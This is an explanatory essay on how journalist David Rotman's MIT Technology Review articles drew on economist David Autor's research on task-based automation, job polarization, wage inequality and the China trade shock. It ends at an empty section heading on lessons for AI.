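# David Rotman's use of David Autor's research on jobs, polarization and new work

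## David Rotman, David Autor and the idea that jobs are made of tasks

David Rotman is a journalist and editor at large of MIT Technology Review, a magazine about emerging technologies. Since 2013 he has written several articles on how automation affects jobs and incomes, often drawing on the work of David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2003, Autor and two colleagues published the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that one has to look at those tasks to see how a machine will affect the job. Much of Autor's research on technology starts from this idea.

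### The journalist and the economist

Rotman covers economics, and his MIT Technology Review profile also lists chemistry, materials science, energy and manufacturing. He has held the title of editor, and Pontin (2014) introduced him that way in *From the Editor*. Rotman's writing on jobs began with a three-part series. He asked whether computers explained weak employment growth in *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (June 2013), then wrote about the gap between the rich and everyone else in *Technology and Inequality* (October 2014) and the ownership of the new machines in *Who Will Own the Robots?* (June 2015). He later wrote about jobs again in articles on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request.

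Autor is a professor at MIT, which also owns MIT Technology Review. The magazine began there in 1899 and describes its coverage as independent of that ownership. This connection is relevant when Rotman quotes an MIT professor, but the MIT researchers in his coverage do not all agree. In the 2013 article, Autor disputes the claims of two others, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

Autor told Clement (2016), in *Interview with David Autor*, that he had studied psychology and never taken an economics class as an undergraduate. From 1989 to 1992 he directed a computer learning centre for poor people at a Methodist church in San Francisco, where he became interested in how technology was changing people's skills and opportunities. MIT hired him in 1999. Since then he has studied how computers change work, how Chinese imports affected American workers, where new kinds of work come from, and what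 makes expertise valuable.

### Sorting the tasks

By the late 1990s, economists had plenty of evidence that industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more university graduates. Many attributed this to "skill-biased" technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that the phrase labels the pattern without explaining it. They wanted to know what computers do that makes educated workers more useful.

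Their answer starts by describing work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. Autor and Price later restated the terms in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (2013), defining a task as a unit of work activity that produces output and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. The distinction matters for pay because a worker keeps a skill after a machine takes over the task, but may no longer find anyone willing to pay for it.

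Autor and his colleagues call a task routine, whether or not it is dull, if it follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down and a conventional computer or machine can carry out. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line counts as routine. Reading the handwriting on a cheque is a minor chore for most adults, but they classed it as nonroutine because in 2003 nobody could state the rules for doing it. In a tightly controlled setting, a machine can often do manual work that seems to require sight and adaptable hands.

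Autor and colleagues then separated manual work from work with information, which gave them four groups of tasks and a prediction for each.

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make these workers more productive. |
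| **Manual work** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

The falling price of computing drives these changes. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall coming after 1980. An employer who can buy calculation that cheaply will stop paying people to calculate. But calculation is usually an input to other work. A manager who gets market figures sooner can make better decisions, and a lawyer who can search the case law more fully can write a better brief, which makes their remaining work more valuable.

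The 2003 paper puts this into a small production model. Output Q depends on routine labour (L_R), computer capital (C) and nonroutine labour (L_N):

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where β lies between 0 and 1.

The equation adds routine labour and computers together inside one bracket because a firm can use either. A worker therefore earns no more for a unit of routine work than the cost of the computer that could do it. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so extra routine input, whether from people or machines, raises the value of each nonroutine hour. If β is one half and the price of computer capital halves, the wage for a unit of routine work also halves and the wage for a unit of nonroutine work doubles. Some workers respond by switching to nonroutine tasks. The equation simplifies by treating clerks and computers as perfect substitutes, but Autor and colleagues note that the argument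 only needs computers to replace routine labour more easily than nonroutine labour. They left cleaning, driving and similar work out of the equation because they expected computers neither to replace it much nor to help it much.

In a later restatement, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) describes such manual and personal service work as "largely untouched" by computerization. That protects the jobs but does little for their pay. Doctors and architects benefit from readily available information, but people who wait tables gain almost nothing from it and compete with the many other adults who could learn the work with modest training.

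### What the 2003 data showed

To test the model, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US Department of Labor reference in which examiners rated the demands of each occupation. They matched these ratings to census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998 and scored each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average is 50. By 1998, routine information work had fallen to 44.4, while nonroutine work with other people, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62.2. The industries that computerized fastest also moved furthest from routine work. In the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, this connection was small and statistically insignificant.

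Jobs also changed while keeping the same title. Between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the dictionary, occupations with larger increases in computer use lost more routine information work and gained more analysis and personal interaction. Changes in routine manual work within occupations had no such link to computer use. The paper uses secretaries as an example. In the 1976 edition of a government careers handbook, they typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. In the 2000 edition, many of them trained new staff and did research on the internet.

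Autor and colleagues calculated that their model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes inside occupations. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The calculations that attribute task changes to computers treat computer buying as an outside cause, although firms presumably choose their computers and their division of labour together, and the paper describes these calculations as "primarily illustrative". The choice of measure also mattered, since with broader composite scores for each kind of task, the decline of routine information work had a statistically significant link to computers only in the 1990s.

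### A bookkeeper's week

A hypothetical bookkeeper in 1980 works 40 hours a week for one firm. The bookkeeper spends 16 hours copying invoices into the ledger, eight adding up columns and matching them to the bank statement, and four filing and sending out bills. Nearly all of this work follows rules. The bookkeeper spends the other 12 hours chasing payments that do not match, deciding how to record transactions that fit no category, and telling the owner whether the firm can afford a second van.

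Then the firm buys accounting software. The 28 routine hours shrink to four, most of them spent typing in handwritten invoices that the software cannot read. The old job now takes 16 hours a week.

What happens next depends on things outside the list of tasks. The owner might fill the spare time with budgets and forecasts, so that the bookkeeper keeps the title but does work closer to an analyst's. Or the bookkeeper might serve two and a half firms in the same week, in which case the software could shrink the occupation without taking over any complete job. A town with 100 such firms would then need 40 bookkeepers instead of 100, unless cheaper bookkeeping attracted shops that had never paid for any.

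The same program can also help one worker and hurt another. Autor's example is the spreadsheet, which let financial analysts do faster and deeper work but may well have replaced some of the work routine bookkeepers did.

### Polanyi's paradox

The 2003 paper drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to explain why programmers could automate the ledger but not the conversation about the van. Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People have a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they gain by experience and use but cannot fully state as rules. A conventional program needs those rules. In 2014 Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and made it the centre of a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium at Jackson Hole.

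His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. They don't follow the usual ranking of skills. Arithmetic and formal logic are hard for people but easy to program, because people invented them as explicit procedures. Balance, eyesight and common sense evolved without anyone having to write down how they work. A hotel cleaner who finds a drink can on the floor throws it away, but puts a perfume bottle found there back on the shelf. In 2003 a computer could not make that judgement, nor could it match a good manager's sense of when to overrule a forecast.

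The paradox explains why machines did not take over such tasks, but machines could still affect them. Autor compares this to building sites, where cranes and excavators do most of what people with shovels used to do, but a site without workers still produces nothing. He made the same point about medicine to Undark in *Five Questions for David Autor*, saying that automated tests generate data that doctors have to interpret.

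Machine learning weakens the limit because nobody has to state the rules. The system finds patterns in examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of chairs, so a computer may be able to do a task that rests entirely on tacit knowledge.

Autor and colleagues knew of such methods in 2003 but set them aside in a footnote because pattern-recognizing software had played little part in the computer revolution until then. That was a fair description of the period they studied, but it ties the model's predictions to that period's technology. By 2022 Autor had concluded that AI overturns the assumption that computers can do only routine tasks, and that the task approach therefore makes fewer clear predictions about what machines will do next. People now routinely use AI to identify birds and draft persuasive paragraphs, two of his 2014 examples of tacit skill.

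Dividing jobs into tasks has held up better as an approach than the forecast of which tasks were safe from automation. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, still relies on the distinction between AI taking over many tasks within jobs and AI taking over whole jobs.

### How many jobs, which jobs, at what pay

Autor distinguishes between the number of jobs, the kinds of jobs and what the jobs pay, though arguments about automation often confuse the three. Much of what he told Rotman makes sense only with that distinction in mind. In the 2013 article he agreed that computers were changing the types of work available, but added that this was "very different from saying technology is affecting the total number of jobs".

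The task model is mainly a theory about kinds of jobs. It predicts that bookkeeping and repetitive assembly will shrink relative to management and medicine. It is much less useful for predicting total employment, which also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall and on what new work appears. Autor rejects the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the "lump of labour" fallacy. He points out that the share of Americans in work rose over the twentieth century even as machines took over more tasks.

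Pay is harder to predict than either. Autor returns to the building site to list three things that decide whether workers gain from a machine. They need to be able to do the tasks that the machine makes more valuable, so a labourer who can handle a shovel but not an excavator will probably earn less. Demand has to hold up as the product gets cheaper. And there must not be so many newcomers that competition removes the gains. This last condition can fail in low-paid service work, because clerks and machine operators who lose their jobs can look for work in cleaning or catering. Wages there may fall even while employers are hiring, and even though computers have not changed the work. Autor therefore describes the model's prediction for wages in these jobs as ambiguous, though it clearly predicts higher earnings for highly educated workers doing abstract tasks.

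Autor reports the results of a February 2014 poll of leading American economists, on whose panel he sat. Eighty-eight per cent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 per cent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade, while 28 per cent disagreed. Autor called the second result stunning. It meant that a plurality of mainstream economists accepted, at least tentatively, that ten years of technical progress had left the typical worker no better off.

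Autor has worried more about the pay and quality of jobs than about their number. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, he expected rich countries to have more job openings than workers over the next two decades. He feared that many of those jobs would require only generic abilities and give workers little chance to learn a skill or earn more as they grew older.

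## The decline of middle-skill jobs in Rotman's articles of 2013 to 2015

Autor's research found that since about 1980, high-paid and low-paid work had made up a growing share of American employment, while the share in middle-skill clerical, sales and production jobs had fallen. Economists call this job polarization. Rotman reported the finding in all three articles of his series, each time alongside others' more alarming claims about technology.

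### How the middle shrank

To test for polarization, economists rank occupations by their pay in a starting year and see which ones grew. In his Jackson Hole paper, Autor used ten broad groups. Managers, professionals and technicians were at the top, and service workers such as cleaners, waiters, carers and security guards were at the bottom. The four groups in between were sales, office work, skilled production and repair, and machine operating and labouring. They made up 60 per cent of American jobs in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012. "Middle-skill" is a loose label for these groups, because they are ranked by pay.

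In an earlier report for the Center for American Progress (2010), Autor found polarization across industrialized economies, which makes a purely American cause unlikely. He attributed the polarization mainly to the automation of routine work and less to trade and offshoring. Weaker unions and the falling real value of the minimum wage played a smaller part.

The task model explains why bookkeeping and assembly shrank, but not why low-paid service work grew. Autor and the economist David Dorn addressed that growth in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013). They argue that automation makes manufactured goods cheaper but does little to lower the price of a haircut or home care. If people want a mix of goods and services, they will spend some of the savings on services, and employers will hire more people to provide them.

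To test this, Autor and Dorn divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They scored each occupation for how routine it was:

Routine intensity = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R, M and A are the occupation's scores for routine, manual and abstract tasks. Bookkeepers score high on the combined measure, while cleaners and managers score low. Autor and Dorn calculated the share of each zone's workers who held jobs in the most routine third of 1980 employment. If computers caused polarization, the zones with more routine work should have changed more.

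Autor and Dorn found that zones with a larger share of routine jobs adopted computers faster and had stronger wage growth at both ends of the pay scale. More workers without a college education also moved into service jobs there. A local boom around 1980 could have produced part of this pattern, so Autor and Dorn also predicted each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950, long before offices had desktop computers, and still found the connection with service jobs.

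Across the country, the share of working hours in service occupations grew by 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005, after three decades of being flat or falling. Among people with no more than a high-school education, it rose from 12.9 to 19.8 per cent. Autor and Dorn calculated that without this growth, employment at the bottom of the ranking would hardly have grown.

This is good evidence that computers changed which jobs people do. Autor's argument with Brynjolfsson and McAfee, however, was about the total number of jobs. The evidence here is much weaker on that question, because a comparison between places cannot detect an effect that is the same everywhere.

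### The "great decoupling"

Rotman's June 2013 article in MIT Technology Review, *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs*, starts with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim that technology had been destroying jobs faster than it was creating them. Their main evidence was a chart in which American productivity and employment rose together for decades after the Second World War. From 2000 productivity kept rising but employment stalled, and by 2011 the gap was wide. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling". A second chart showed that median income did not rise as the economy grew. Brynjolfsson told Rotman he was confident that technology explained both the strong productivity growth and the weak job growth.

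The difficulty is that productivity and employment are linked by simple arithmetic:

Growth in output ≈ growth in output per hour + growth in hours worked

If workers produce 2 per cent more per hour and the economy's output also grows by 2 per cent, total hours worked stay the same. Hours rise only when output grows faster than productivity. After 2000, output mostly did not grow that fast, but a slump in spending could cause that as easily as rapid automation.

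Autor agreed that employment had sagged after 2000, as the chart showed, but said nobody knew why and there was "not a lot of evidence it's linked to computers". He also questioned whether productivity had grown strongly over the decade, since economists measure it in different ways. If it had not, a sluggish economy would be enough to explain the missing jobs.

Two Harvard economists were also cautious. Richard Freeman doubted that technology could change so many industries quickly enough to explain the recent figures. Lawrence Katz said there was no historical pattern of technological change reducing the number of jobs over a long period, though he thought it was an open question whether digital technology would be different.

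The weakness of the job market was not in dispute. Two months after Rotman's article, Autor and Dorn (2013) noted in *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class* that the United States still had two million fewer jobs than before the recession. The share of adults in work was four percentage points below its 2000 peak.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the American economy added more than 19 million jobs between 2013 and 2023. Computers kept getting cheaper and more capable over that decade, so employment should have stayed low if they had been the main thing holding it down. The recovery is strong evidence against a lasting decoupling, though it doesn't show what caused the sag after 2000. Brynjolfsson had told Rotman he was not ready to conclude that economic progress and employment had diverged for good.

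### Does the headline fit the article?

The article leaves open a question that its headline treats as settled. Rotman gives many examples of technology eliminating particular jobs, including welding and painting in car plants and white-collar work in post offices and customer service. But he writes that evidence of machines displacing workers on a large scale "is not all that easy" to find.

Rotman visited Kiva Systems, which made robots that carried racks of goods to warehouse workers, who might otherwise spend 70 per cent of their time walking. A warehouse with the robots could handle up to four times as many orders as a similar one without. If both have the same number of staff, each order takes as little as a quarter of the labour, and at that rate the number of jobs holds steady only if orders quadruple. Mick Mountz, Kiva's founder, doubted that the robots had put many people out of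 work, because his customers were growing so fast that they could not hire enough staff. Rodney Brooks, whose company made a factory robot called Baxter, compared robots to electric drills, which make builders more productive without taking their jobs. Both men were selling robots, which is a reason to treat their reassurance with some caution, but Mountz was right that the effect on employment depends on how much the business grows.

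The headline is fair if it means that technology destroys some jobs, which nobody in the article denies, but it goes beyond the evidence Rotman presents if it means that technology reduces the total number of jobs. The line beneath it, about "reducing the need for people in many jobs", is closer to what he found.

In *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* (2013), a rebuttal to Brynjolfsson and McAfee published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ben Miller and Robert Atkinson argued that people who worry about automation count the jobs a machine removes but forget what happens to the money it saves. If an insurer needs fewer clerks, the savings go to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as higher wages or to the owners as profit. Whoever receives the money then spends or invests it, which creates work elsewhere.

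This is a good reason not to assume that job losses in one industry reduce employment overall. The argument is weaker in a slump, when people and firms may hold on to the money. The clerk may also still be worse off, since the new jobs may be in another city, require other skills or pay less. Autor could accept most of the ITIF argument about total employment and still worry about polarization.

### Inequality and the "barbell"

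In *Technology and Inequality* (October 2014), Rotman turned from the number of jobs to their pay. He compared two explanations for the fortunes of the very rich. The French economist Thomas Piketty emphasized "supermanagers", executives whose pay has little visible connection to their performance. Brynjolfsson emphasized "superstars", such as software entrepreneurs who can sell the best product to the whole world at almost no extra cost.

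Autor thought the differences among the other 99 per cent were "a much bigger deal". Adjusted for inflation, the gap in annual earnings between the median man with a college degree and the median man with only a high-school diploma doubled, from $17,411 in 1979 to $34,969 in 2012. For women it grew by about 80 per cent, from $12,887 to $23,280.

Autor explained the comparison with the very rich in *Skills, Education, and the Rise of Earnings Inequality Among the "Other 99 Percent"* (2014). If the increase in the top 1 per cent's share of income since 1979 had been divided among all other households, each would have received about $7,000 a year. Over the same period, the income gap between a household with two graduates and one with two high-school leavers grew by about $28,000.

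Technology is only part of the reason. Rotman notes that growth in the number of college entrants slowed sharply in the late 1970s, which made graduates scarcer just as employers wanted more of them. He then describes polarization as a later development, using Autor's image of a "barbell-shaped" job market with strong demand at both ends. Despite the demand at the low end, competition for cleaning and restaurant jobs pushed down wages in those jobs for much of the 2000s.

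### Was change speeding up?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also believed that technology was transforming work faster and faster. Autor disagreed, citing research with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu which suggested that productivity growth was neither accelerating nor concentrated in industries that used computers heavily. Rotman doesn't name the study, but his description fits *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), which Acemoglu and Autor wrote with three colleagues. They compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with those that invested less. They found only limited signs of faster productivity growth in the heavy investors outside computer-making, and none after the late 1990s. Output in those industries also fell relative to others. This casts doubt on the idea of a computer revolution in manufacturing, because an industry that can produce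 more cheaply would normally sell more.

Later evidence mostly supports Autor. Deming and colleagues measured what they call churn by adding up the changes in each occupation group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. For example, sales fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880, and the decades from 1940 to 1970 were the most turbulent. The measure misses changes inside occupations, such as secretaries moving from typing to research, so it probably understates what computers did. But it does not support the view that the job market of the early 2010s was changing at record speed.

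Autor's forecast about machines has been less accurate. He told Rotman that recognizing objects and coping with suddenly changing surroundings would remain hard or expensive to automate "for decades to come". In February 2015, four months after the article, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an image classifier that made fewer errors than a human tester on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2026, AI was routinely used to recognize objects in pictures.

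Coping with changing surroundings has proved harder for machines, though here too there are exceptions. In Rotman's 2013 article, the MIT engineer John Leonard predicted that "the semiautonomous taxi will still have a driver", but Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020. In May 2026, Rotman was still waiting for fleets of driverless trucks on the highways.

Autor reasoned that if machines were going to struggle with these human abilities, the market for middle-skill jobs might be stabilizing, and many middle-skill workers could do well by learning to use digital tools. Rotman called this "an unusual spot of optimism". But office work's share of employment, as measured by Deming and colleagues, kept falling, by 12 per cent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 per cent in the decade after.

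### Autor's small part in "Who Will Own the Robots?"

The last article in the series, *Who Will Own the Robots?* (June 2015), is mainly about whether the owners of new technology will get most of its rewards. It begins with Hod Lipson, a roboticist who feared that technology was now creating better jobs but fewer of them.

Autor appears only briefly. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he tells Rotman that the hollowing-out of the middle "has been going on for a while" and began decades ago. Rotman adds that the recession of 2007–2009 may have sped up the loss of well-paid repetitive jobs. This agrees with Autor's 2010 report, which found that the recession hit middle-skill jobs much harder than jobs at either end but did not change the direction of the trend. Autor's remark also undercuts the article's alarm, since the recent advances in AI and 3D printing that worried Lipson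 cannot have caused a trend that started around 1980.

### The case against polarization

The main objection came from Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), a paper from two left-leaning Washington think tanks. They denied that polarization explains why American wages became so unequal, though not that computers change work.

They pointed out that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, through periods with very different trends in wage inequality. By their calculations, only low-wage occupations gained employment share in the 2000s, so employment did not polarize in that decade. Most of the growth in wage inequality was between people in the same occupation, so workers moving between occupations could not account for it. They put more blame on government policy and on workers' loss of bargaining power.

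Atkinson reached a similar conclusion from a more pro-business position. The NZ Herald quotes his example of professional basketball, where pay became unequal because of changes such as free agency, which lets players sell their services to other teams, rather than because technology eliminated the middling players.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. Deming and colleagues divided occupations into three pay groups and found large gains at both the top and the bottom between 2000 and 2010, so by their figures polarization continued through that decade. But Deming, describing the 2000s in Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025), said people had worried about a "downward ramp", in which low-paid jobs grew and middle- and high-paid jobs did not. That is much closer to what Mishel and colleagues had found.

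Autor's best reply is that, under his theory, wages need not follow employment. Technology could also contribute to unequal pay within an occupation, because computers change the tasks inside a job and may help one accountant more than another. But if technology can have effects within occupations as well as between them, the number of middle-skill jobs is a poor measure of how much of the rise in inequality technology caused. Autor's evidence that employment has polarized is strong, but it does not fully explain wage inequality.

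### The end of the barbell

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor predicted that polarization "will not continue indefinitely", in a passage that For Work / Against Work reproduces. He thought many middle-skill jobs would survive because they combine routine tasks with others that need judgement or personal contact, and employers cannot easily separate the two kinds of task.

Polarization did stop, but because low-paid occupations stopped gaining employment share, not because middle-paid occupations recovered. Deming and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2022 middle-paid occupations lost about two percentage points of employment share, much as before. Low-paid occupations also lost about two points, and high-paid occupations gained slightly more than four.

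Much of this came from the service jobs at the centre of Autor and Dorn's study. Their growth stalled in the early 2010s, and by 2024 service employment outside health support was close to where it had been twenty years earlier. Retail sales fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of jobs between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping. The pandemic distorted some of these figures, and Deming and colleagues left open whether the faster change after 2020 would continue.

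Pay at the bottom improved over part of the same period. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that employers competing for scarce workers after the pandemic raised low wages faster than high ones. They estimated that this reversed about a quarter of the increase in wage inequality since 1980. Deming and colleagues cite the study to explain why service employment stopped growing, since higher wages give employers a reason to hire fewer people. That explanation makes sense for the years after 2020 but is weaker for a stall that began almost a decade earlier.

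Autor suggested to Rotman in 2014 that the earnings gap between low- and high-skill jobs might level off. For a few years it even narrowed, but mainly because workers were scarce, not because machines had reached the limits he expected.

### Rotman looks back

Rotman returned to his 2013 article in *A Reality Check on the AI Jobs Hysteria*, which MIT Technology Review published on 26 May 2026. He recalled writing it when jobs were scarce and worry about automation was a popular theme. He grouped it with two warnings from 2016: a White House report that automated vehicles could eliminate 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. "None of these predictions came true, of course," Rotman wrote.

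He gave two reasons. Forecasters were often wrong about how fast the technology would advance, and they overlooked how many different tasks make up a job. AI now helps to screen medical images, but there are more radiologists than ever, because they also interpret results and talk to patients. Autor had wrongly expected object recognition to stay difficult for machines. This mistake weakened his view of employment less than one might expect, because radiology, which depends on that task, still grew after machines learned it.

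Rotman is a little too critical of his 2013 article. In it, he asked whether technology would cause lasting unemployment but did not predict that it would. He also included Autor's objection that jobs can change a great deal without much change in the employment rate. In his 2026 article, Rotman does not mention Autor but gives similar advice, that readers should worry less about the end of work and more about the people whose jobs disappear or get worse.

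## The China shock as a warning about AI

Rotman's main finding in *A Reality Check on the AI Jobs Hysteria* was that AI had not yet had much large-scale effect on American employment. Near the end, he warned that the country had misjudged an economic upheaval before. In the China shock, a rapid rise in imports from China destroyed factory jobs in many parts of the United States, and researchers took years to understand the damage.

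Rotman's evidence in MIT Technology Review came largely from official statistics. Unemployment was lower in occupations where AI could perform or speed up a large share of the tasks than in occupations less exposed to AI. People were also not leaving exposed jobs in large numbers for manual work that was safer from AI. Erika McEntarfer, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her in 2025, pointed him to census data showing that only one in five companies used AI in any part of their business. She thought AI was unlikely to transform the labour market until it had transformed companies. Rotman acknowledged that AI might already be hurting young people who wanted jobs in software and a few other fields.

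He then recalled that the China shock had "caught flat-footed" a country whose economists generally welcomed freer trade. He thought AI could harm far more workers and wanted governments and businesses to use the time they had to prepare, especially by retraining people.

Rotman does not name Autor here, although Autor established the finding with David Dorn and the trade economist Gordon Hanson. The magazine had interviewed Autor on the subject in July 2025, and MIT's notice of *The latest threat from the rise of Chinese manufacturing* (2025) lists "China Shock 2.0" among the topics. Autor has also warned about a new kind of competition from China. MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* recounts that he described the country that year as a much fiercer rival in robotics, telecommunications and AI. Rotman was concerned with a separate danger, that of software replacing American office workers.

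### Tracing the damage to imports

Annual American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell by a third. The timing alone does not show that imports caused the decline. Consumers' tastes might have changed, or American furniture makers might have run out of wood, an example Autor gave Clement.

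Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, looked for the answer in differences between places. They used the 722 commuting zones from Autor and Dorn's study of polarization and calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries:

Exposure of zone i = Σ_j (L_ij ÷ L_j) × (ΔM_j ÷ L_i)

L_ij is the number of workers in industry j in the zone, L_j is the number in that industry nationwide, and ΔM_j is the rise in Chinese imports in that industry. L_i is the total number of workers in the zone. A zone with a tenth of the country's toymakers is assigned a tenth of the rise in toy imports. The formula adds up these amounts across all industries and divides the total by L_i.

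To separate Chinese competition from events inside the United States, Autor and colleagues looked at what China sold to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. A shortage of American wood would not make Germans buy more Chinese furniture. If sales of Chinese furniture soared in all these countries at once, China had probably become better at making it or able to sell it more cheaply. They based their estimates on the part of the rise in American imports from China that could be predicted from China's sales to the other countries.

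The method could still give misleading results if new machines had weakened furniture makers in every rich country at once, and Autor and colleagues could not rule this out. But they found that the zones most exposed to Chinese imports after 1990 had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the previous two decades, so a long-running local decline is an unlikely explanation.

Rotman blames the damage on "free-trade policies", but China's own market reforms also made its goods more competitive. The research measures the combined effect, so its estimates do not show how much harm American trade policy caused by itself.

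### An example with two towns

Suppose the American furniture industry employs 500,000 people, and annual imports of Chinese furniture rise by $10 billion over a decade, or $20,000 per furniture worker. Two hypothetical towns, Ashby and Barton, each have 30,000 working-age adults. In each, 20,000 people have jobs, 2,000 of them in factories. All of Ashby's factory workers make furniture, but in Barton 1,000 make furniture and the other 1,000 bottle milk, which faces no Chinese competition.

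Ashby's share of the new imports is $40 million, or $2,000 per worker in the town. Barton's is $20 million, or $1,000 per worker. The $1,000 gap is close to the actual gap between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure from 2000 to 2007.

Autor and colleagues estimated that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age adults in manufacturing jobs by 0.60 percentage points and the share with any job by 0.77 points. Ashby would therefore end the decade with about 180 fewer factory jobs than Barton and about 230 fewer people in work. Of those 230, about 65 would be unemployed and 165 would not be looking for work. Employment fell nearly three times as much among people who had never attended college as among those who had.

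Autor and colleagues found no clear movement of people out of the areas exposed to Chinese imports, and other local industries did not hire enough to make up for the lost factory jobs. Trade economists had generally expected workers to move between industries and regions until the losses were spread thinly across the country, leaving a laid-off furniture worker in North Carolina little worse off than a similar worker in Houston. Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 per cent for each $1,000 of exposure, and these pay losses were in jobs outside manufacturing. About one in ten of the people who lost work went onto federal disability benefits.

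### How many jobs, and for how long

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated national job losses from Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011. A comparison of industries suggested that direct competition eliminated 560,000 manufacturing jobs, about a tenth of the total decline in manufacturing employment. Including the effects on suppliers and customers raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million across the economy. An iron-ore mine, for example, loses business when the steel mills it supplies shrink. A second method, based on commuting zones, gave an estimate of 2.4 million jobs.

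The paper describes the industry-based estimates as a conservative lower bound, but in 2016 Autor told Clement that the 2 million figure was "something of an upper bound". Both descriptions are defensible because the calculation leaves out jobs lost when laid-off workers spend less, which would raise the figure, and jobs that trade helped to create elsewhere, which would lower it. The 2 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

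In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that competition from China stopped intensifying around 2010, but that employment rates and incomes in exposed zones were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been. Zones with few graduates and a narrow range of industries fared worst.

Later research showed that a place can recover even if the people who lost their jobs there do not. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers through government records from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, new jobs outside manufacturing more than replaced the factory jobs lost in exposed places. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled nearly all of these new positions. Most of the former factory workers kept working but did not move into the growing industries, and they never fully made up their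 lost earnings. The share of residents with jobs also stayed low, even though the number of jobs had recovered.

If Ashby followed this pattern, it might have a new hospital and as many jobs as before, while a furniture maker laid off at 45 was still earning less at 60.

### Did the jobs disappear or move?

The economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang objected that the China shock mainly moved jobs from one region to another. They also argued that consumers gained a great deal from cheap imports and that automation, not trade, was the main cause of factory job losses. In *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It*, Pethokoukis (2025) used their argument to question fears about AI.

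The objection about regions is the hardest to answer, because a comparison between places shows only how much worse one did than another. Ashby would end up 230 jobs behind Barton if it lost 280 jobs and Barton lost 50, but also if it lost 130 and Barton gained 100. The two towns together lose 330 jobs in the first case and 30 in the second. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar criticism and argues that people have widely misunderstood the research.

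Autor and his co-authors accept that their comparisons show relative effects. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for extra hiring in unaffected industries within the same commuting zones and found no reliable sign of it, but this test would miss new jobs in other parts of the country. The national total of jobs lost therefore remains in doubt, though the evidence that exposed places did worse than others is much stronger.

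According to the 2021 paper *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, the United States as a whole gained from trade with China, though probably not by much. But many commuting zones ended up with lower average real incomes, even with generous estimates of the savings from lower prices. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that nothing in the paper challenged the idea that free trade raises GDP.

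Heckman and Fang could be right about automation and the local findings could still hold. Even the larger estimate, 985,000 manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports, is only about a sixth of the manufacturing decline between 1999 and 2011, so other causes could account for much of it. In the 2013 study, zones with more routine jobs lost more manufacturing work, but accounting for this hardly changed the estimated effect of imports.

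### What carries over to AI

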